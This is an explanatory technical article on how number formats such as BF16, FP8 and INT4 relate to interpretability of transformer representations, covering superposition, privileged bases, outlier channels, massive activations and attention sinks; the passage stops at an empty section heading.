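# How Hardware and Numerical Formats Shape the Interpretability of Learned Representations

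## Number formats, coordinates and readable features

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes. A network's intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers that a chip must store, round and multiply. Chips handle some kinds of numbers, in some arrangements, much faster than others, so engineers have moved language models from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then to 8-bit, and on the newest hardware to 4-bit.

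Whether this matters for interpretability depends on how a network stores what it has learned. Rounding acts on each number in a list separately, but a property the network represents, such as a text being in Korean or a noun being plural, may occupy a single number or spread over all of them. If low-precision arithmetic pushed such properties onto single coordinates, a researcher could inspect the coordinates one by one. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the choice of tools depends on whether coordinates carry meaning. If they are arbitrary, a researcher learns no more from reading one than from reading a random direction, but if they are meaningful, methods that ignore the choice of axes discard real structure.

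### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The residual stream is the sum of that vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The layers do all the computing. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get an input, works on that input, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it back to the stream. Each coordinate of the stream is called a channel. Small models have a few hundred channels, and large ones can have tens of thousands.

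Attention layers, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token alone. A feed-forward layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. ReLU, a common choice for this function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's outputs are the neurons.

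A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has channels. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the channels by 100 to one, as do the neurons in the later layers. All the information that the earlier neurons pass to the later ones must fit in these channels.

### Features as directions

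A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when the activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions,

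x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present.

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. In their smallest demonstration, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored more than two, at overlapping angles, when they were rare. Because of the overlap, an active feature also registers as a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features seldom coincide, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the noise.

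Superposition can make individual neurons hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Superposition can't fully explain polysemantic neurons, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in networks they had made too sparse for superposition to occur.

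To untangle the mixture they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ, with fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here b is a constant offset, and wᵢ and cᵢ are learned numbers that determine when feature i switches on. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the fᵢ, and the second penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero for any given input. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE expressed the activations of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 features. A person can then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. Because the directions dᵢ may point anywhere, an SAE can find readable features in a layer whose individual neurons are hard to interpret. For the same reason, finding them is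 not evidence that features line up with the axes.

### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged when something about the network or its training makes its axes behave differently from random directions. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function does this because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a layer with two units receives the vector (1, −1). ReLU turns it into (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes in which ReLU is applied, so the layer's axes are part of its computation. This also encourages features to align with neurons, since a feature with its own neuron can have its own threshold, while two features on one neuron pass through as a sum. However, Elhage and colleagues warn in the toy-model paper that features often fail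 to align with a privileged basis.

No such function acts on residual channels. Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. One complication is that the normalization step before each layer has a learned multiplier for each channel. *PrismQuant* (2026), a method for running models at low precision, folds these multipliers away before rotating the stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) names the multipliers as one thing that can single out channels. Another is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately.

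Current evidence suggests that residual axes are nearly arbitrary. For each channel in one model, de Varda and colleagues found the best-correlated channel in another model and measured the correlation on held-out sentences, then repeated the procedure after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models they compared, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual bases of independently trained copies of one architecture differ, to a first approximation, by a uniformly random rotation. The two findings are compatible, because a first approximation could easily leave out a difference of 0.02 in correlation.

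### Axis-aligned versus readable

A coordinate axis can be special without meaning anything to a person, and directions that people can interpret need not lie along an axis. For example, researchers find the gender direction in word embeddings by taking the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The direction is readable because they can state in one word what it stands for, but it is not axis-aligned, and there is no reason to expect any one coordinate of the embedding to encode it.

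Meta's language model LLaMA-2 is the opposite case. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that channel 1512 of the model's residual stream stands out in the attention output weights of all 32 layers. Structure that falls on the same channel in every layer is clearly axis-aligned, but the paper doesn't link the channel to a concept. It suggests only that layers may use such channels to write to the stream.

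De Varda and colleagues similarly distinguish convergence from content. Researchers can test whether the same axes recur in independently trained models without any notion of meaning, but they need an outside standard to test whether an axis tracks sentiment or grammatical number. Even an axis that passes both tests can be polysemantic, since it may carry more information about sentiment than a random direction does and still respond to several other things. A number format could therefore change alignment without changing readability, so evidence about alignment cannot replace evidence about readability.

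### Integer and floating-point grids

A number format is a finite grid of values, and storing a number means rounding it to a nearby grid point. A grid is characterised by its range (the magnitudes it covers) and its spacing (the distance between neighbouring points).

Integer grids are evenly spaced. Symmetric INT8 runs from −127 to 127 in steps of 1, and symmetric INT4 from −7 to 7. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the power of two, and the mantissa bits set the digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits make the spacing finer. The gaps between values widen as the numbers grow in magnitude. *StatQAT* (2026) states that with M mantissa bits, the spacing doubles every 2ᴹ points.

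| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 65,500 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | – | – | 127 | 1 |
| INT4 | – | – | 7 | 1 |

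BF16 is the most common format for training language models, as *ZipCCL* (2026) notes, although the optimizer's updates stay in FP32. BF16 keeps FP32's range but gives up most of its digits. The range matters because gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, can be very small. FP16's normal range only extends down to about 2⁻¹⁴, according to *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023), so engineers who train in FP16 have to scale their gradients up first. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, trained in BF16 without this scaling and matched FP32 results on image, speech and translation models with no retuning.

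No single 8-bit floating-point format suits every use. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. The 4-bit floating-point grid has only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), a comparison of low-bit formats on medical recordings, contrasts these values, which are dense near zero and sparse near ±6, with the evenly spaced values of INT4.

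Narrow grids need help, so engineers divide a group of numbers by a shared scale before rounding. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, give the recipe, which in simplified notation is

s = max|x| / Q, x̂ᵢ = s · round(xᵢ / s)

where Q is the largest value on the grid, "round" moves a number to the nearest grid point, and x̂ᵢ is the value that the computation then uses in place of xᵢ.

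Suppose the vector x = (1, −0.4, 0.05, 0.003) is stored in INT8. Its largest value is 1, so the step s is 1/127, or about 0.0079. Dividing by s gives (127, −50.8, 6.35, 0.38), rounding gives (127, −51, 6, 0), and multiplying by s gives (1, −0.402, 0.047, 0). The last entry became zero because it was less than half a step, while the others have at most small errors. If the first entry is 20 instead of 1, the step grows to 0.157 and the result is (20, −0.472, 0, 0). The third entry, 0.05, is now also rounded to zero, solely because the first entry is larger.

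The difference in spacing is visible at four bits. The original vector becomes (1, −0.429, 0, 0) in INT4 and (1, −0.333, 0.083, 0) in FP4. The floating-point grid keeps the small third entry nonzero but has a larger error on the second.

Whether INT8 or FP8 is more accurate depends on how much the largest value in a group exceeds a typical one. Chen and colleagues measure this with the crest factor, the largest magnitude divided by the root-mean-square of the group. By their calculation, INT8 is more accurate than FP8 when the crest factor is below about 7.6, and less accurate above it. They also measured weights, activations and gradients in Llama-3.1-8B. A quarter of the tensors had crest factors above roughly 12 with coarse scales, and above about 3 with one scale for every 32 numbers. A large value makes the other numbers that share its scale less accurate, so smaller groups limit how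 many numbers it affects. This is the reasoning behind formats such as NVIDIA's NVFP4, where only 16 numbers share a scale.

### Kurtosis and what it misses

A researcher who wants to know whether activations favour the axes needs something to measure. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed kurtosis, a standard statistic for heavy tails. For numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

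kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Many papers, including *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah compute kurtosis across the channels of each token's vector, then average it over many tokens. They argue that if features point in random directions, each adds roughly Gaussian values to the channels. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be 3. A value well above 3 therefore means that the axes are privileged.

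A single large channel can dominate kurtosis because the measure uses fourth powers. Suppose a token's vector has 1,280 channels, the width of the model they tested. Let 1,279 of them follow a standard Gaussian, and let the last one equal 20. The average square is (1,279 + 400) / 1,280, or about 1.31. A standard Gaussian has an average fourth power of 3, so the average fourth power here is (3 × 1,279 + 160,000) / 1,280, or about 128. Dividing 128 by 1.31² gives a kurtosis of about 74, an excess of 71. (The mean is slightly above zero, but correcting for it barely changes the result.) The last channel supplies 98% of the fourth-power total. Without it, the kurtosis would be 3, because the other 1,279 channels have no special alignment with the axes.

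A high score shows that at least one large quantity lies on an axis. If the same 20 units had pointed in a random direction, each channel would have received only about 0.56 of them, and the kurtosis would have stayed near 3. But a high score does not show that features in general are axis-aligned, and a fall in kurtosis may mean only that a few very large channels have disappeared. The example exaggerates, though not wildly, since 20 to 60 channels reached magnitudes above 6 somewhere in the test text in a typical layer of the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined.

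A low kurtosis score is ambiguous too, because features that lie exactly on the axes still give a kurtosis of 3 if their strengths follow a Gaussian. Kurtosis also doesn't measure whether a person can interpret the channels.

### Four routes from hardware to features

Hardware could influence a network's features through rounding during or after training, through training methods people adopt to suit low precision, and through differences in how efficiently it runs each operation.

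Rounding during training is the most direct way number formats can affect learned features. In BF16, the gap just above 1 is 0.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. A weak feature can therefore disappear when it is added to a strong one in the same channel, but it survives in a separate channel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with the conjecture that this is why the axes of the residual stream become special. Four-bit training rounds much more coarsely, and Dong and colleagues found that it rounds activations to zero more often than weights.

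Rounding after training can only preserve or damage the features a network has already learned. Even at a fixed number of bits, the choice of grid makes a large difference. Micikevicius and colleagues took BERT Base, an older language model that scored 88.2 on a question-answering test at 16 bits, and converted it to two 8-bit formats without retraining. It scored 76.9 in INT8 and 88.1 in FP8. Test scores like these do not show which features the rounding damaged.

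People also change how they train networks to suit the number format. A single value of 20 can make the rounding grid too coarse for its neighbours, so engineers have reason to build networks that never produce such values, or to handle the channels that do differently. Dong and colleagues observed that large values drift from channel to channel early in four-bit training and later settle in a few persistent "hot channels", which makes them easy to target. A method that prevents these channels from forming changes how the network aligns with its axes, even without any rounding.

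Finally, hardware can affect readability by making some network designs faster than others. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers very quickly, and few laboratories will train a large model in a design that runs slowly on them. A network in which most activations or weights are zero might be easier to read but still be rejected because it runs too slowly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected in 2021 that the most readable way to represent a computation would probably differ from the most efficient way. However, they were comparing two ways of writing down the same network, which leaves open whether networks trained under a preference for efficient operations also learn less readable features.

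## Outlier channels found when models were run in 8 bits

In 2022 the largest downloadable language models had about 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 350 gigabytes, too much for a university server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards. At 8 bits they take up 175 gigabytes and fit. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to convert such models to 8 bits without any loss of quality. The usual methods worked tolerably on mid-sized models but failed on large ones, and the researchers traced the failure to a handful of residual channels whose values were far larger than all the others.

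### One large value on a shared scale

In the introduction's INT8 example, raising the first entry of (1, −0.4, 0.05, 0.003) to 20 turned the last two entries into zero. Real models contain larger values. Dettmers and colleagues found a median of −58 in the most common outlier channel of a 13-billion-parameter model. A first entry of 60 raises the step to 60/127, or about 0.47, so values smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude round to zero. The vector becomes (60, −0.47, 0, 0).

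Outside the outlier channels, values usually lay between −3.5 and 3.5. With a step of 0.47, that range contains only 15 grid points, from −7 to 7 steps. Symmetric INT4 has the same 15 points, so a single value of 60 reduces the other channels to four-bit resolution even though their values are stored in eight bits.

Separate scales for separate tokens do not solve the problem. A layer multiplies a token's vector x by a weight matrix W, and each output is a sum over channels:

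yⱼ = Σₕ xₕWₕⱼ ≈ s · tⱼ · Σₕ qₕrₕⱼ

Here qₕ and rₕⱼ are the rounded integers, s is the token's scale, and tⱼ is the scale for column j of the weights. The chip adds up products of integers, which is fast, and applies the two scales once at the end. But an outlier channel is large for most tokens, so it inflates s for most tokens. A separate scale for each channel would isolate it, but such a scale varies within the sum and cannot wait until the end. (Later methods get around this by moving part of the scale into the weights beforehand, or by rotating the stream so that no single channel stands out.)

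### Six channels in a 6.7-billion-parameter model

The table shows the perplexity Dettmers and colleagues measured for five models on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
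| INT8, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| INT8, one scale per token and weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With separate scales for tokens and weight columns, 8-bit arithmetic worsened results by 0.55 points at 2.7 billion parameters, 0.83 at 6.7 billion and 4.03 at 13 billion. In 8 bits, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the one half its size. In a second test on Meta's OPT models, accuracy on common-sense questions broke down from 6.7 billion parameters onward and fell to chance level.

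To find the cause, the researchers looked for channels that reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because handling all values above it separately stopped the loss of quality. They set the other two thresholds so that only one channel would qualify in their smallest model. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such channels. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had six, which produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens.

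Dettmers and colleagues report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected by outliers jumps from about 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected jumps from 35% to 75%. This is weaker evidence for a size threshold than it appears, because the models on either side of the jump, EleutherAI's GPT-J and a larger model from Meta, differ in more than size. When the researchers ordered the models by perplexity instead, the outliers spread smoothly. Outlier values also vary between models of similar size. The median in the main outlier channel was −23 in Meta's 125-million-parameter model and −7 in a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size.

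The network depends heavily on these few channels. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random channels. It also cut the average weight that attention heads gave to their top-ranked token from about 40% to 20%.

The remedy, called mixed-precision decomposition, splits the sum in two. Any channel with a value above 6 goes into a small 16-bit multiplication, and the others, more than 99.9% of all values, stay in 8 bits. In the example, removing the 60 leaves 0.4 as the largest value, which shrinks the step to 0.0031. The other three entries become −0.4, 0.0504 and 0.0031, so even the smallest does not round to zero. The method cut the memory needed by BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 1.96. It ran small models more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic, but sped up multiplication of matrices of the size found in a 175-billion-parameter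 model by a factor of 1.8.

### Two channels in BERT

Researchers had already found such channels in BERT, a Google model trained to fill in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization step that multiplies every channel by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for channels where both the factor and the constant were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 channels, 308 and 381, met this criterion.

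Disabling both channels, which means setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of channels raised it to only 2.31 on average. The two channels mattered most for different tasks. When channel 308 was disabled, scores fell by 23 points for a version of BERT trained to rate how similar two sentences are, but by only 2 for a version trained to judge grammar. When channel 381 was disabled, they fell by 4 and 22 points, respectively.

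When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both channels before training the model on each task, the model lost less than three points on every task. The rest of the network could evidently supply what the tasks required if it had a chance to adjust. This is evidence against reading the earlier result as a sign that each channel stores its own kind of linguistic information.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that values in BERT's two outlier channels, 308 and 381, correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data, much more strongly than values in random channels do. The correlation peaks in the early layers for channel 308 and in the middle layers for channel 381. With both channels disabled, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom.

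Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the outliers also changed BERT's attention. In many heads, most tokens normally attend to punctuation or to the markers that open and close the input, and this pattern vanished without the outliers. They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest that vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens may be too small to produce them. Token frequency can't be the full explanation, however, because they found two influential outlier channels in a vision transformer, whose image patches do not come from a vocabulary of tokens with different frequencies. Disabling both channels cut its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

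### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a second kind of extreme value. They call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found values around 2,600 in a layer whose median magnitude was 0.2. These occurred only in channels 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of a text and on the first full stop or line break.

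An outlier channel is large for most tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs in one channel at one token. Using a criterion close to that of Dettmers and colleagues, Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier channels in LLaMA-2 7B and 25 in the 13B version. None of them carried massive activations. This is partly by definition, since a channel that is large on two tokens in 4,096 can't meet a criterion that requires 6% of them. But it also means that the channels with massive activations have typical values on ordinary text. Later papers often fail to distinguish the two, and some credit Dettmers and colleagues with discovering both.

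Massive activations are worse for a shared scale. If the largest value is 2,600, an INT8 grid has a step of about 20, which would round every value with magnitude below 10 to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a few massive activations can dominate the scale when engineers quantize activations or the stored results of attention.

To find out what the values do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA-2 13B to zero raised its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, but setting them to their average over 100 other texts left it at 4.88. The 7B version responded in the same way. The models therefore need these values to be present but not to vary with the text, so the values act like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever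 its input.

### How a spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through the network, mainly in LLaMA and Qwen models. They use the terms "spike tokens" and "spike channels" for the tokens and channels where these activations occur. They count each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a separate block.

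In LLaMA-2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Before that, the values for spike tokens are no larger than those for other tokens. The stream is a running sum, so the extreme values stay in it unless a later block subtracts them. The blocks that follow contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those channels, until block 62 adds values of about the same size as the extreme ones but with the opposite sign. This returns the stream to its normal range before the model makes its prediction.

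The fourth block is a feed-forward layer of a type called SwiGLU, which multiplies its input by two matrices and then multiplies the results together, entry by entry:

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for spike tokens in this block, SiLU changes its input very little. Each neuron is then the product of two linear functions of h, and the output on channel k is a quadratic function, hᵀSₖh, with a matrix Sₖ that depends only on the weights. In spike channels, a single eigenvalue λₖ of this matrix dwarfs the rest, which leaves

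F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ(s · h)²

where s is the corresponding eigenvector, a fixed direction in the space of inputs. If the component of the input along s doubles, the output quadruples. The spike channels share nearly the same s, so they all spike together, and the ratio between them is fixed by their λₖ whichever token sets them off.

A token spikes if the earlier blocks have turned its vector towards s. This happens almost automatically for the first token, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to and attention therefore reduces to the same matrix for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of LLaMA-2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in the first position, and 99.65% of them became spike tokens. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention acts on them in nearly the same way.

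SwiGLU makes large activation spikes easy to produce, but they also occur without it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain linear layers in place of SwiGLU had a maximum activation of 688, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. In the model with linear layers, the spikes grew over many layers instead of in one.

### Attention sinks

The next step is normalization, which precedes every block. It divides a vector by its length, multiplies the result by the square root of the number of channels, which is 64 for LLaMA-2 7B, and scales each channel by a learned multiplier. In a spike token's vector, two channels account for nearly all of the length.

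The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA-2 7B have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, as the fixed ratio suggests, normalization turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7. The normalized vectors are almost identical, even though the first token's spikes were more than three times as large. A value of 0.2 elsewhere in the first vector shrinks to about 0.004, so almost nothing remains of the token's original contribution.

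Attention uses this constant vector. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the scores into positive weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the values according to those weights. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that the weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. Most of the surplus goes to a few uninformative tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. According to the survey, the first token in LLaMA and similar models often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

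Spike tokens have nearly the same vector after normalization, so they also have nearly the same key in every text, and an attention head can learn to direct its queries towards that key. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors of sink tokens and ordinary tokens are nearly perpendicular before the key matrix is applied. Afterwards their cosine similarity is about −0.55, so the keys point away from each other. The queries of ordinary tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.50 with the sink's key.

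The value matrix maps the sink's vector to almost zero, so a head that puts most of its attention on the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This lets the layer leave a token's representation nearly unchanged. Sun, Chen and colleagues had described the effect somewhat differently, as a constant that attention adds to every token. The two accounts differ on the size of the contribution, but in both it is independent of the text.

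Chen, Lee and colleagues extended the replacement test by removing the spike tokens' vectors from the computation and inserting keys and values averaged in advance over other texts. At 16 bits, LLaMA-2 7B kept its accuracy of 62.44% on common-sense questions, and Mistral 7B lost about one point. At four bits, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 5,860 with plain rounding, 425 when the activations were rotated, and 6.31 with the replacement method. Rotation is a standard way to reduce outlier channels, so most of the excess perplexity that remained after rotation probably came from the spikes.

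### Artifact or function

A trained model fails without its massive activations, but that does not show that a network has to develop them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, sorts the literature into two camps. One regards massive activations as an artifact of the usual architecture, because researchers can shrink them with little or no harm to the model. The other regards them as functional, arguing, for example, that attention sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together in deep networks, or that massive activations regulate gradient flow during training.

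Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the outliers are an artifact. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with one change to the standard recipe, and recorded the largest activation and the sink ratio, a measure of how common attention sinks are.

| Variant | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
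| Bounded function instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Sinks and spikes changed independently, which suggests that sinks do not require spikes. An extra normalization step removed most of the spike but left the sinks in place, while training only on predictions with a long context made the spikes ten times larger and removed most of the sinks. Perplexity hardly changed in either case. This is strong evidence that a network can do without massive activations if it learns without them from the start. Sun, Chen and colleagues had also eliminated them this way, by giving a small GPT-2 model explicit attention biases.

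Vemula defends the functional view with a different architecture. Spikes might arise because the residual stream serves both as working memory and as the place from which the model reads its answer. The new design separates these roles into a scratch stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream that they can only add to, and the model makes its prediction from the protected one. If the double role caused the spikes, the protected stream should have none, but they still appeared there in models of 160 and 290 million parameters. The larger model's protected stream had an outlier channel whose magnitude was 3.4 times as high on the first token as on the average token. A stronger penalty on writing to the stream raised that ratio to 4.7.

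The result is not decisive. The outlier occupies channel 22 in both streams and may have been copied from the scratch stream to the protected stream, which receives its content through a map that starts out as an exact copy. The standard 290-million-parameter model is also an odd baseline, since its largest channel was 28 times the median but no larger on the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier channel and not a massive activation by the definitions above. All the designs also reached about the same perplexity, including one that suppressed the outliers, as we would expect if the outliers were an artifact.

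Much of the disagreement is about what "functional" means. Both camps accept that massive activations serve a real purpose in existing models. Experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that models can achieve the same purpose in other ways. Kovaleva and colleagues had seen something similar in BERT, which needed its two outlier channels only if it had learned its task with them in place.

### How training selects a channel

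McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied how spikes develop during training. They used their own small models, with 51 million parameters, and checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models released for this kind of research.

Chance determines which channel ends up with the spike. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in random seed have no channel in common among their three largest. In the model that the researchers followed in detail, the channels that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. Over the rest of training, mid-sized channels shrank until the few largest were much larger than all the others.

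One proposed explanation for why large values are useful is that they protect a sink from excessive updates during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there during the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. Normalization divides the gradient that reaches a token by the token's overall magnitude, so doubling the magnitude halves the gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this by deleting large channels one at a time in a small model. The product of gradient and overall magnitude stayed nearly constant, whichever channel they removed. Deleting the largest channel changed the magnitude by only about 5%, so it was one contributor among several. In fully trained models a few channels dominate, so the result may not carry over to them.

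The shielding effect sets a lower limit on the spike's magnitude but no upper limit. The upper limit comes from weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the researchers' experiments, the spike's peak height varied with the inverse square root of the decay strength, so four times the decay gave half the peak. Without any decay, the spike never peaked during the run. This agrees with the 7-billion-parameter models in the table above, where turning off weight decay tripled the largest activation. The Adam optimizer counteracts the decay and sustains the large channels.

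### What the large channels encode

A researcher can use channel 1415 of LLaMA-2 7B to tell whether a token is either the first in the text or the first full stop or line break. The replacement tests showed that the exact size of a large value carries almost no further information, so the channel is readable only in this narrow, yes-or-no sense.

The evidence on outlier channels is thinner, because Dettmers et al. and the two BERT studies only set them to zero. Zeroing a channel removes both any constant it carries and any information about the text, so the results don't show which loss caused the damage. There are signs that the constant part is large. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers et al. analysed, six of the seven outlier channels had values on only one side of zero. In BERT, part of each outlier is a constant that the normalization step adds to every token. The correlation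 with token frequency is the best evidence that the channels also carry something that varies.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) describes one possible use for such a constant. Tuomi averaged the residual stream of Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 over many texts. The average is far from zero, and it inhibits the feed-forward neurons, most of which are off most of the time. Removing the stream's component along this average direction at one layer raised the share of strongly active neurons from about 1% to nearly 10%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction raised it by 0.15 percentage points. The average direction therefore acts as a shared threshold that a neuron's input must overcome.

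Large, one-sided channels must contribute to such an average, though Tuomi does not establish how much of the threshold comes from them. In a smaller, more direct test on 16 sentences, Tuomi replaced Phi-2's extreme channels at one layer with their average values, which left 87% of the model's top predictions unchanged. Removing the whole average direction left 70% unchanged. So the extreme channels behave mostly like constants, but their variation affects some predictions. The threshold can't explain outlier channels everywhere, because Tuomi found it in every family of models except OPT, the family in which Dettmers and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at 8 bits.

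These values are as clearly axis-aligned as anything in a language model, and a few of them are enough to produce a very high kurtosis score. For example, Vemula reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for the standard 160-million-parameter model.

The outliers' function does not explain why each is concentrated in a single channel. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a spike spread over all the channels in a fixed pattern could attract attention and dampen gradients just as well. It would also be much easier to store in 8 bits. Something else in training must therefore favour single channels.

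## Experiments on whether rounding makes the axes special

At 16 and 32 bits, experiments since 2023 mostly contradict Nanda and Silverstein's conjecture that networks keep large and small features in different channels so that rounding doesn't erase the small ones. The conjecture implies that number formats already influence how networks arrange their features, and that coarser formats should do so more. The experiments instead suggest that the training algorithm makes the axes special, though it isn't the only cause.

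### What the conjecture predicts

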